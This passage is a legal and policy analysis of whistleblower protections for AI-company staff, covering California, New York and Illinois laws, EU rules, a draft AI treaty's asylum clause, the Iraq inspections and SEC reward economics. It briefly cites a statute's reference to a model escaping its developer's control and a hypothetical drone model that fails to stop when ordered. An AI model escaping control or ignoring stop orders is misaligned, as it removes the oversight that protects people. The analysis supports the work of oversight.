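Most of the companies that build frontier models have their headquarters in California, so its laws matter most. Section 1102.5 is the older and broader of the two that apply. It protects employees who report information that they have reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a federal, state or local rule. This holds even if reporting is part of the employee's job, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1102.5*. That helps people who test models for dangerous behaviour, because an employer could otherwise argue that they were only doing their work. An employee who wins can recover damages and, since 2020, legal fees, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

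SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, extends protection to some dangers that break no law. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". Under the definition on the legal reference site FindLaw, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
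- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that these conditions exclude a cyberattack directed by a person, whatever its scale. They also exclude a risk of 49 deaths, or of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. Someone who has just seen an alarming test result may find it hard to judge whether the expected harm is large enough to qualify.

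Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents" may report these dangers when no law has been broken. LawAI thinks a court could read that restriction broadly enough to include information-security staff, or narrowly enough to cover only part of the safety team. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* traces the restriction to amendments in the first week of September 2025. Earlier drafts covered all employees, contractors and board members.

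SB 53 protects a covered employee who warns of a foreseeable catastrophe, so the newspaper is too harsh when it also lists the statute as giving no protection before harm occurs. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, which is much less than proof.

Large developers must also run the anonymous internal channel with monthly updates described earlier. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except those a report accuses. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to win a retaliation case under SB 53. LawAI notes that someone could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no retaliation claim. If few people are eligible to use the channel, the company might also be able to guess who wrote a report, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid it from trying.

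An employee who does have a claim can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. According to FindLaw, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. Such an order may help more than the fine, which is at most $10,000 per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, SB 53's threshold for a large developer, takes in that much in about ten minutes.

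Damages could cost the employer far more. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it, or roughly $245,000 to $317,000, in equity. Courts would probably let an employee recover lost equity, but the statutes do not explicitly mention it, and Ganz and Koch want that added.

Even a protected report may prompt no action. California's attorney general receives warnings of catastrophic risk, but LawAI finds no clear mandate for the attorney general to intervene if the company has broken no law.

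SB 53 would also miss many of the projects an AI treaty is meant to catch. It applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. In January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have done so. The MIRI draft would ban training runs a hundred times smaller, so a little-known company could secretly break the treaty without becoming a frontier developer under SB 53.

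Section 1102.5 could fill this gap if Congress wrote the treaty's limits into American law. The company's engineers would then be reporting an ordinary violation of the law, whatever the size of the model. Many existing protections would apply at once, which is a practical argument for Rotblat's demand that countries put the treaty into their own law.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

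The final text of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), does not itself protect people who report, though an early bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, had a section on employees' rights. Employees will rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which is better than California's in two respects. It covers independent contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. LawAI adds that serious harm to a single person can be enough.

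From 1 January 2027, when New York's RAISE Act takes effect, any member of the public will be able to report a critical safety incident to a new state office. The State Senate's text of the Act requires the office to review incident reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review those from the public, so an insider who reports as a member of the public can't be sure that anyone will read the report.

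Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Its whistleblower section closely follows SB 53 and covers the same narrow group of employees. Those employees can also report to a state agency, but the act creates no private right to sue. The state's older Whistleblower Act will matter more for most people because it already protects any employee who tells a government agency in good faith about a substantial and specific danger, as the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* shows.

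SB 315 also amends the older act to protect good-faith disclosure of any violation of the new AI law. The new clause names no recipient, unlike the clauses on reporting other violations and dangers. A court might therefore apply it to an employee who went to the press, but that protection is uncertain until a judge rules.

In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive sets minimum protections that each member state writes into its own law. Cleary Gottlieb wrote in January 2026 that the directive would protect people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation starting on 2 August. Before then, it covered reports about AI only if they also involved another subject covered by the directive, such as product safety or personal data. The directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives in some circumstances, which SB 53 does not. LawAI thinks this omission could deter people from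 reporting in the San Francisco area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

The directive's protection depends on a breach of a listed law, so an engineer who reports a danger that breaks no law may be better protected in Illinois than in an EU country that has adopted only the minimum. The EU gives contractors more protection than California or Illinois does.

### The bill in Congress

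The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps for the whole United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats, and a member of each party introduced a companion bill in the House. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report weak security that might let someone steal a model, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if that failure was lawful. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* notes that the bill would apply well beyond frontier developers. Workers could not waive these rights by contract.

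Bullock and Arnold thought in June 2025 that the act was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen. By January 2026, CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) described federal proposals on AI as stalled. As of early December 2026, the act appears not to have become law. If it does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The delay makes the state laws more important just as they face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations.

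### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to want limits on these laws. If a statute protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a competitor could hire one well-placed engineer and learn secrets that cost billions of dollars to develop. LawAI, which supports stronger protection, accepts this argument and adds that publishing details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign governments copy it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that covering more people would also increase the number who might use the protection unfairly.

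These arguments are strong against disclosure to the public but much weaker against confidential reports to officials. Covering engineers under the statute does not change which trade secrets they know, and a report to a regulator does not give those secrets to a competitor. American law has made this distinction since 2016. A person is immune from trade-secret claims for disclosing a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Lawmakers could extend that immunity to reports of serious dangers that break no law, without allowing anyone to publish a model's code.

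The aviation, car and railway industries also have secrets worth protecting, but the San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for those industries protect contractors and let workers report hazards before anyone is hurt. Ganz and Koch want broad protection, but they do not recommend that American law cover disclosure to the public, because this would have no precedent in the United States.

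The companies' case is even stronger under a treaty, because the inspecting body may employ citizens of a rival power, who could take a company's methods back to their own country. The narrow reports that Baker and colleagues propose, which exclude model files and code, would address much of this concern.

### A contractor on a classified project

Suppose an engineer in California works for a small firm that tests AI models. A large developer hires the firm for a classified Defense Department project, and the engineer finds that a model meant to control armed drones sometimes fails to stop when ordered. A failure could kill hundreds of people. The project is lawful, and both companies want to continue.

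Section 1102.5 covers the engineer as an employee of the testing firm, but the engineer has no legal violation to report. SB 53 covers some dangers that break no law, but it protects the developer's employees, and LawAI notes that firms hired to evaluate models get no protection. In *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), Greenberg Traurig warns companies that California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two employers jointly liable. The engineer might therefore persuade a court that the developer was also the engineer's employer.

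Even that might not help, because SB 53 excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". New York and Illinois adopted the same exclusion in their AI laws. The exclusion matters in practice because the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025.

The general whistleblower laws of New York and Illinois are more likely to cover such a danger. But a state official is unlikely to have clearance for the project, and giving classified test results to someone without clearance can be a crime. An engineer in Europe would have similar trouble, because the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and the Whistleblower Directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

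The engineer's best protection is section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code, an older federal law that is not specific to AI. It forbids defence contractors and subcontractors to punish employees for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees may report to an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials. The law gives no new right to disclose classified information, so the engineer would still have to follow secrecy rules. Separate rules apply to work for intelligence agencies.

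This could work well if a contractor were hiding a fault from the Pentagon. It is less promising if the government's leaders know about the project and want it, because every outside recipient is then part of the state the engineer is accusing. Members of Congress may still challenge a president, especially one from the other party, but they can't pass classified findings to foreign inspectors on their own authority.

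Immigration law makes reporting harder for the engineer's foreign colleagues. Classified American work is largely reserved for citizens, but many people in unclassified jobs in the industry hold visas that depend on their employer. Someone with the common H-1B work visa usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave, and a retaliation case can take far longer. Ganz and Koch propose letting visa holders who report wrongdoing stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe it took place.

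If the engineer took the drone results to an international inspecting body, none of the American laws would protect the disclosure. SB 53 allows reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term, but it is very unlikely to include an organisation of foreign states. The testing firm could dismiss the engineer, and federal prosecutors could bring charges under the laws on defence information. A new American statute could remove both threats, but the government accused of breaking the treaty would also enforce that statute.

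## Asylum and safe passage guaranteed by treaty

A treaty can offer whistleblowers a safe place outside the accused government's territory, which a domestic law cannot. Clark and Sohn promised asylum to people who reported violations and to their families, and Article X, paragraph 2 of the MIRI draft does the same. The promise is meant for people whose own state is breaking the treaty, and that state also runs the courts, issues passports and guards the border.

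### What the MIRI draft promises

The version on the book's website, *Article X*, protects people who "in good faith" provide "credible information" about actual, attempted or planned violations, or about other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. It covers employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers and researchers, so an engineer, an electrician and a chip broker could each claim protection for reporting the same hidden project. An electrician who honestly mistook a lawful data centre for a forbidden one might still be denied protection if the information was not considered credible, and the draft does not say who would decide.

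The clause protects only people who report to the treaty's agency or to a member state. An American engineer could therefore take evidence directly to Chinese officials and claim protection. An engineer who went to a newspaper, as Vanunu did, would not be protected. Governments would probably find the clause easier to accept if it covered only reports to the agency.

The draft also protects "Associated Persons", meaning relatives and close associates who helped with the report or are in danger because of it. This makes sense, because a state can silence an engineer by threatening a brother. But the draft defines these associates as whistleblowers too, and it offers asylum to whistleblowers "and their families". If an engineer and five endangered colleagues each have a partner and two children, the clause, read literally, entitles 24 people to asylum because of one report.

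The ban on retaliation covers dismissal, blacklisting, threats, visa cancellation, criminal action, imprisonment and restrictions on movement. The draft also voids secrecy contracts where they would limit a protected report, which would have settled the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements for reports of treaty violations. Secrecy laws are a harder problem because the draft does not expressly override them, and a government could claim that it was prosecuting the engineer over an unrelated secret in the same document.

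Mistreating a whistleblower in itself violates the treaty, which is useful because an arrest may be easier to prove than a hidden training run. The treaty's Executive Council could respond by requiring more monitoring, making the state give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. In the later version by Scher and colleagues, however, the council's first members are the United States and China, and it can order a challenge inspection only by consensus. If a finding of mistreatment also needed consensus, either country could block one against itself.

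The later version also has a more serious flaw. Paragraph 2 requires the treaty's technical body to protect a whistleblower's identity and disclose it only when strictly necessary. Paragraph 4, which the website version lacks, requires the same body to pass everything it receives about compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A Chinese or American engineer's report would therefore reach the engineer's own government, and it might identify its author even without a name on it. Negotiators would need to exempt insider reports from paragraph 4.

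The draft also makes unauthorised disclosure of an identity a violation, but international bodies may themselves make such disclosures. Curran's *International Human Rights Protections for Whistleblowers* describes a complaint that a UN expert took up in 2017. Staff of the UN's human rights office alleged that it had told the Chinese government which of 13 named activists and dissidents were expected at its meetings.

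### An earlier and stricter text

The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's safeguards contain no comparable promise. Scher and colleagues point out that an informant's only protection from a vengeful government would be whatever that country's own law provided.

Lawyers, scientists and doctors drafted the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention to show what a ban on nuclear weapons might look like. The United Nations circulated a revised text at the request of Costa Rica and Malaysia, but governments never negotiated it. Its clauses on reporting are much stricter than MIRI's in several ways.

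| Question | MIRI draft | Model Nuclear Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Must people report violations? | No | Yes |
| What does the treaty expressly override? | Secrecy contracts | Employment contracts and national security laws |
| Can the state prosecute someone for reporting? | No, if the prosecution counts as retaliation | No; it may not arrest or try them either |
| Can the person appeal against a national court's decision? | The draft has no procedure for this | Yes, to the treaty's agency, whose decision is final |
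| Who can claim asylum? | Whistleblowers and their families | Anyone whose report puts them in danger where they live |
| Does the treaty provide travel documents? | Yes, and secure transit | No |
| What about someone who took part in the violation? | The draft does not address this | The agency may exempt them from punishment if they confess before it learns of the violation elsewhere |

The appeal is the boldest of these provisions, since few governments would let a foreign body overrule their courts in a secrecy case. It would give other states a clear ruling to act on, though it would not itself free anyone from prison.

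The clause on confession fills a gap in the MIRI draft, because the engineer who knows most about a forbidden training run has usually worked on it. When deciding whether to exempt someone, the agency would consider how serious the violation was and whether its consequences had already occurred or could be reversed. In AI cases, these criteria would favour an engineer who came forward before the run finished over one who waited until the model was in use.

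### Would a whistleblower count as a refugee?

Until such a treaty exists, someone who flees after reporting a secret project has to rely on ordinary refugee law. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who are outside their own country and have a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. An engineer would usually have to argue that they feared persecution because of their political opinion.

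Fear of prosecution alone does not make someone a refugee, even if they broke the law for political reasons. The UN refugee agency's handbook distinguishes persecution from punishment for an ordinary crime, and almost every country makes it a crime to disclose defence secrets. The case is stronger if the punishment is excessive, the trial is unfair, or the authorities are really punishing the person's opinions, including opinions they wrongly attribute to that person. Vanunu's secret trial and 11 years in solitary confinement would support a claim much better than a short sentence after an open hearing.

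Courts have accepted some whistleblowers as refugees or left open the possibility of doing so. In 2000, an American appeals court held in the case of a Filipino customs officer that exposing corrupt officials can express a political opinion. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal took a similar view that year of a Ukrainian businessman's complaint about corruption. Both cases involved conduct that the state officially condemned. A secret AI project might be government policy, which would help prosecutors claim to be protecting legitimate secrets. But exposing a government's policy is also more clearly political than reporting a colleague who takes bribes.

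Human rights law also gives the engineer some support. Curran cites a letter that David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, sent to Israel in 2017 about a tax official who had reported corruption. Kaye wrote that states must protect whistleblowers from several kinds of reprisal, including prosecution for breaking secrecy laws. His letters did not bind governments, and the official had already received 28 convictions and a sentence of probation. A treaty that made reporting lawful would carry more weight with an asylum judge, because the state would be punishing something it had promised to allow.

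Scher and colleagues suggest that the Refugee Convention may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement to cover AI whistleblowers. It would be simpler to put a separate right to asylum in the AI treaty, as the Model Convention does for nuclear weapons, because the Refugee Convention has more than 140 member countries, many with little stake in AI. A separate right would also apply whatever the person's motive. Someone who reports out of anger at a manager may have no political opinion to prove, but can be in just as much danger.

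Existing law does more for people who are already abroad. The Refugee Convention forbids states to send refugees back to danger, though it does not oblige them to admit refugees. The Convention against Torture forbids returning anyone who would face a real risk of torture, whatever they have done. Many extradition treaties exclude political offences such as treason and espionage. An engineer may therefore be safest reporting while at a conference abroad, which gives a cheating government a reason to keep its engineers at home.

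### Getting out of the country

A whistleblower who leaves the country can still be stranded in transit. The United States revoked Edward Snowden's passport in June 2013, and he spent more than five weeks in the transit area of a Moscow airport before Russia gave him temporary asylum. Several countries he had asked for help replied that he would have to be on their territory to apply. The MIRI draft's safe-conduct documents would help someone in that position if airlines and border officials accepted them. Its clause on secure transit matters because whistleblowers can also be abducted abroad, as Vanunu was when Israeli agents seized him in Italy.

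Someone who cannot reach the border may seek refuge in a foreign embassy, but general international law gives diplomats no right to grant asylum there. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations bars local police from entering an embassy without the consent of its head, and it also requires diplomats to respect the host country's laws. American embassies do not grant asylum, though in exceptional cases they shelter someone in immediate danger.

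Even after someone reaches a foreign embassy, the host government can wait and refuse to let them leave the country. The Chinese astrophysicist Fang Lizhi and his wife took refuge in the American embassy in Beijing in June 1989, after the army crushed the protests in Tiananmen Square. They stayed for more than a year before the government let them leave.

Some Latin American states agreed on a stronger rule in a convention they signed in Caracas in 1954. The embassy's government decides whether the person is wanted for a political offence, and the host must then provide safe passage out of the country. States do not always follow this rule. In April 2024 Ecuadorian police broke into the Mexican embassy in Quito and arrested a former vice-president, hours after Mexico had granted him asylum.

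An AI treaty could apply the Caracas rule to the inspectors' offices, including the building where employees make their compulsory visits. Under the MIRI draft, stopping a whistleblower from travelling would count as retaliation, but the draft does not provide a place for the whistleblower to stay while the inspectors and the government argue.

In January 2003, a young man in Iraq ran in front of weapons inspectors' vehicles shouting "Save me!" and they let him get into one. He was carrying a notebook, which UN officials said was empty, and they handed him over to the Iraqi authorities, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Iraqi scientists refuse private U.N. interviews*. Nobody could have judged on the spot whether he knew anything. A treaty that protects only people with credible information therefore needs a rule for how to treat them in the first few days, before anyone has checked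 what they know.

### The offer to Iraq's scientists

Those inspectors had unusually strong powers to interview people. *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002), as published by the Arms Control Association, let them interview anyone they chose in private, inside or outside Iraq, and help interviewees and their relatives travel abroad. It also required Iraq to name everyone who had worked on its weapons programmes. It did not mention asylum, or what would happen to a scientist after the interview.

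Hans Blix led UNMOVIC, the UN body that inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile sites. A week after the Security Council adopted the resolution, he raised practical difficulties with taking people abroad, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003*. Some American officials wanted to remove weapons experts by force if they refused to leave. Blix replied that his inspectors would not abduct anyone and were not "a defection agency", according to The Scientist's *Spiriting away scientists*.

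Hussam Mohammed Amin, the Iraqi official in charge of dealing with the weapons inspectors, said in December 2002 that the government would not threaten a scientist who preferred an interview abroad (PBS, 2002). By January 2003 he had told journalists that nobody was prepared to go (MEED, *Blix and El-Baradei brief UN on weapons inspections process*, 2003).

Few scientists would even speak privately in Baghdad. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) records that inspectors asked 28 people for interviews without an Iraqi observer, and all refused at first. Three changed their minds after the government promised to "encourage" people to accept. According to the Iraq Inquiry, 10 out of 38 had agreed by 7 March, seven of them in the previous week. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003) gives the final count as 14 interviews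 out of 54 requests.

The IAEA, which handled the nuclear side, interviewed 17 people. According to the Iraq Inquiry, they first refused to speak without an Iraqi observer, then agreed to come alone if the conversation was taped. Only two eventually spoke in private and off tape. A witness or a recording can protect interviewees who may later have to show the authorities that they gave nothing away. In a press statement, the IAEA (2003) described a case in January in which inspectors flew to a site by helicopter for a private interview, but the person would talk only with an Iraqi official in the room.

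No scientist appears to have gone abroad for an interview. On 7 March Blix had not yet requested such interviews but intended to do so "shortly". The IAEA had settled the arrangements for its own interviews abroad by the time inspections stopped. The inspectors left Iraq on 18 March, just before the American-led invasion.

The timing suggests that the scientists were responding to their government more than to the UN's offer. They accepted after Iraqi officials started to encourage them to, and most did so as American forces gathered for an attack. American officials talked of letting a scientist travel with as many as ten relatives, but Blix expected that the regime would still have someone left behind to punish.

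Iraq is nevertheless a poor test of whether asylum persuades people to reveal a violation. It turned out to have no stockpiles of banned weapons, so most of the scientists had no major secret to disclose. A scientist who knew of a real programme would have had more to tell and more to fear. The UN's offer was also weaker than the MIRI draft's because it did not guarantee a new home.

### Programmes for defectors and informants

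Scher and colleagues cite two US laws as precedents for giving selected people a home. The CIA Act of 1949 allows the government to admit up to 100 people a year for reasons of national security or intelligence. That limit includes immediate family, so it would cover 25 defectors if each brought a partner and two children. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 provided up to 750 visas for experts in nuclear, chemical, biological and other advanced fields. Congress revived the programme in 2002 and raised the limit to 950.

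A third programme, the S visa, dates from 1994. It lets the United States admit up to 200 people a year who can help American authorities investigate or prosecute a crime, and up to 50 who have information about terrorism. Close relatives can come too. Admissions have usually fallen far below these limits, partly because a law-enforcement agency has to apply on the person's behalf.

The three programmes have enough places for an AI treaty, since a single good report can expose a project, but their terms fit less well. American officials choose whom to admit under all three, so a whistleblower could not count on a place before speaking. The 1992 law selected scientists for their expertise and did not require them to disclose anything. None of the three helps an American who exposes a violation by the United States. A treaty would have to bind China, or preferably several smaller countries,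 to admit that person.

### Objections to asylum

A government whose secrets have been exposed will probably see asylum as a reward for treason. Avery (2013), in *Protecting Whistleblowers*, replies with Rotblat's appeal to a loyalty to humanity. A government may be more persuaded by the argument that it signed the treaty, so the whistleblower is holding it to its own promise. The Model Convention limits asylum to people in danger. MIRI's draft has no such limit for whistleblowers, and adding one would make it harder to call asylum a reward. Exile would also be a heavy loss for most engineers with good careers.

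Other people might gain from asylum, which would give them a reason to invent a story. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi who sought asylum in Germany in 1999, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States used his claims to argue for war. The inspectors found no such laboratories, and he admitted in 2011 that he had lied. According to the IAEA, Blix later accused the American and British governments of failing to examine the defectors who were their main sources.

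Requiring credible information does not fully solve this, because it gives applicants a reason to exaggerate. But if only the danger is judged, a person can create that danger by making a false accusation. A sensible compromise would be to give temporary shelter to anyone with a plausible fear of retaliation, and to decide on permanent asylum after checking both the danger and the person's honesty. Someone who was honestly mistaken could then stay, but a proven liar could not, unless sending them back would expose them to torture or persecution.

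The most difficult objection is that a state could use whistleblower protection as cover for recruiting a rival's engineers who know how to train forbidden models. The Soviet Scientists Act gives governments some grounds for this fear, because it openly sought experts in weapons and advanced technology. If every party obeyed an AI treaty, these engineers' most dangerous skills would be of little use to any of them, but a state that fears cheating cannot assume that its rival is obeying.

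Resettlement in a third country would answer much of this objection. The United States and China could agree in advance on a list of countries that neither controls, and the inspecting body could check that whistleblowers did not return to restricted research. This would mean some monitoring of people who had already taken a great risk for the treaty, but it would be less intrusive than tracking thousands of researchers. A whistleblower could also agree to it in exchange for a safe place to live.

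## Paying people who report

Asylum gives a whistleblower somewhere to live but does not replace a lost career. In 1961 Szilard proposed also giving whistleblowers a tax-free award of $1 million, worth more than $10 million today. The accused government would pay it, and the recipient would have to return it if the information later proved invalid. Clark and Sohn also promised rewards but left the details to the UN General Assembly.

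Rotblat had doubts about these proposals because he thought people should report out of a deeply felt moral obligation, and he feared that rewards would encourage false reports. He accepted that money might be a useful inducement in some cases and did not object to covering expenses.

Szilard's refund rule was meant to deal with false reports, but it implies that the government would pay before knowing whether a report was true. Someone who had just fled abroad would need money quickly, and might have spent it by the time inspectors found nothing. Today's domestic whistleblower programmes avoid this risk by paying only after a case succeeds, which can leave the person without income for years.

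### How the SEC pays

Recent American proposals for AI are modelled on the SEC's whistleblower programme, which Congress created in 2010. To qualify, a person must volunteer original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. The SEC then pays between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects. The awards come from a fund of penalties paid by violators.

The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) says that officials award a higher percentage for important information and continued help with the investigation, and a lower one to people who waited unreasonably long to report or took part in the wrongdoing. In fiscal 2025 the SEC reduced eight awards for delay and four for involvement. A similar rule for AI would let an engineer who had worked on a forbidden training run collect a reduced award for reporting it, and would favour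 those who came forward early.

The amounts vary greatly from year to year. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) gives the latest total, for the year that ended in September, and *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) gives the earlier totals.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Number of awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
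| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The averages are higher than a typical award. According to Wang, by August 2026 three people had received almost 90 per cent of that year's award money, and 14 had received less than $500,000 each.

Most people who send a tip get nothing. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, some 12,000 of them from two individuals. Excluding those, it received about 300 tips for every person it paid. This is only a rough guide to the odds, because cases take years and the people it paid had mostly reported in earlier years. A person whose tip fits a successful case has a better chance. In the same year, the SEC rejected claims from 275 people and paid 48, or about 15 per cent of those whose claims it decided.

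Even a valuable report may earn nothing. One whistleblower in 2025 explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses, but the SEC paid no award because it had collected no money from the violator. The agency can also pay fewer awards when it brings fewer cases. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that enforcement actions fell to 348 and monetary relief to about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026.

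### How large a reward has to be

In 2016, the law professor Yehonatan Givati published a model of the best reward for reporting a violation. As Beri and Baker summarise it, the reward should rise with the violator's expected gain and the reporter's personal cost, but stay below the sanction.

The minimum reward needed to make reporting worthwhile depends on how much the reporter would lose and how likely they are to be paid. Suppose a person cares only about money, would lose L by reporting, and has a probability q of receiving a reward R. They come out ahead on average only if q × R is greater than L, so the reward must be more than L ÷ q. A researcher who would lose $10 million and has a 10 per cent chance of an award therefore needs a reward of $100 million to break even.

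A loss of $10 million is about 18 years of the median pay that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic's engineers. A few people have more at stake. Beri and Baker mention OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's claim that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone giving up that much would need a $1 billion award at the same odds.

Awards of this size require very large fines. To pay $100 million, the authorities would have to collect about $333 million at the SEC's top rate of 30 per cent, or $1 billion at its lowest rate of 10 per cent. The larger sum is nearly as much as the monetary relief from all the SEC's cases in fiscal 2026.

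Better protection reduces the reward needed. The $100 million figure assumes that the researcher is certain to lose $10 million. If a safe channel cut the chance of that loss to one in five, the expected loss would be $2 million and the break-even award would fall to $20 million. A government short of money might do better to spend it on secure channels first.

The more a company can gain from a violation, the harder it is to deter. If it can gain $200 million by cheating and faces a $500 million fine, it must expect at least a 40 per cent chance of exposure for cheating to be unprofitable. If the gain doubles, so does the necessary chance of exposure. Larger rewards can raise that chance by persuading more witnesses to report. Beri and Baker expect both the violators' gains and the witnesses' personal losses to be unusually high in AI, so they suggest paying more than 30 per cent unless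 the fines are large enough to make up the difference.

Capping the reward below the fine prevents a company and its employee from colluding to profit from it. If a company faced a $100 million fine and its employee could collect $120 million for reporting it, the two could break the law together, pay the fine and divide the remaining $20 million. But the cap can also let the company bribe the employee to stay silent for less than the fine.

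Suppose the fine is $500 million, the award is $150 million, and a report has a 10 per cent chance of leading to both. The researcher with $10 million to lose would gain $5 million on average by reporting, since the average award would be $15 million. The same report would cost the company $50 million on average. The company would therefore gain by paying the researcher $6 million to keep quiet, but silencing 20 people at that price would cost $120 million, which is more than the fine it could expect. Rewards should therefore work better against a large project than against a small one.

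Beri and Baker's model also accounts for Rotblat's fear of false reports. They argue that false reports weaken a law only when they lead to honest companies being fined. If an honest company has a 30 per cent chance of paying the $500 million fine and a cheating one has a 40 per cent chance, cheating adds only $50 million to the expected cost. A company that could gain more than that by cheating would have no financial reason to obey. How well rewards deter cheating therefore depends on how well the tips are screened.

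### What moved 30 whistleblowers

Few people who report wrongdoing seem to have made this calculation. To find out what motivated them, Beri and Baker randomly selected 30 cases, dating from 1978 to 2020, from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic studies to record 58 facts about it. They used Wikipedia only for names.

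People often describe their own motives flatteringly, so Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case and marked a motive as unclear when the evidence was thin. One person could have several motives.

| Motive | Cases where it was present | Cases where it was unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 26 (87%) | 4 |
| A grudge | 10 (33%) | 9 |
| Money | 8 (27%) | 0 |
| Protection or anonymity | 8 (27%) | 3 |
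| Social standing | 1 (3%) | 10 |

Money might have been the only motive for just one of the 30 people, Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. But only four of the 30 used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so money may have been a rare motive mainly because few had any prospect of it.

Between 57 and 67 per cent of them suffered retaliation for reporting, depending on how many of the unclear cases involved it. At least eight were harassed, six lost their jobs unjustly and four received death threats. Three of those four worked for private companies. Reporting damaged the careers of roughly half the group and helped the careers of at least five.

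Before they spoke, at least 43 per cent of the whistleblowers feared retaliation, 47 per cent faced social pressure, and 40 per cent did not trust anyone to act on the report. A reward can compensate for a lost job, but it does little to persuade someone who expects officials to ignore them. Regular, published payments might, because they are evidence that somebody followed up earlier reports.

In every case Beri and Baker chose, the whistleblower got the information out, so they cannot tell directly from the data what separates people who report from people who stay silent. They tried to compensate by noting what they could about colleagues who had known and said nothing.

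The sample also favours famous cases. The SEC protects the identities of the people it pays, so someone who reported for money and collected it quietly would probably not be on either list. People who suffered no retaliation may also be missing, because their stories are less memorable. The true share of people with a financial motive could therefore be higher than 27 per cent, and the true rate of retaliation could be lower than 57 per cent. The sample is also small. Even if it were random, eight out of 30 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12 to 46 per cent.

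### Whether money drives out conscience

The finding on moral motives is less open to doubt, because a study with a different sample produced a similar result. Beri and Baker cite a 2010 study in which Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had reported fraud by drug companies. All had filed lawsuits that could bring them 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered, yet the motives they gave most often were integrity, justice and altruism. They had good reason to stress their better motives, but the prospect of money had plainly not stopped them from acting.

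That does not settle whether rewards discourage other people from reporting. Economists call this effect "crowding out". A payment can make a moral act feel like a sale, so someone who would have done it for free no longer wants to. If 87 per cent of reporters have a moral motive and rewards put off one in ten of them, a programme would lose about nine reports in every hundred. It would have to attract more new reports than that to increase the total.

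Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, which Beri and Baker cite, found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing overall. The evidence was conflicting on whether rewards crowd out other motives for reporting. Beri and Baker conclude that the benefits of rewards seem to outweigh the drawbacks, which is probably right for ordinary corporate crime. It is less certain for a treaty, because people who report violations may risk exile or a treason trial, and researchers cannot expose participants to those risks. A programme could reduce the risk of crowding out by letting people refuse the money or give it to charity.

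### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

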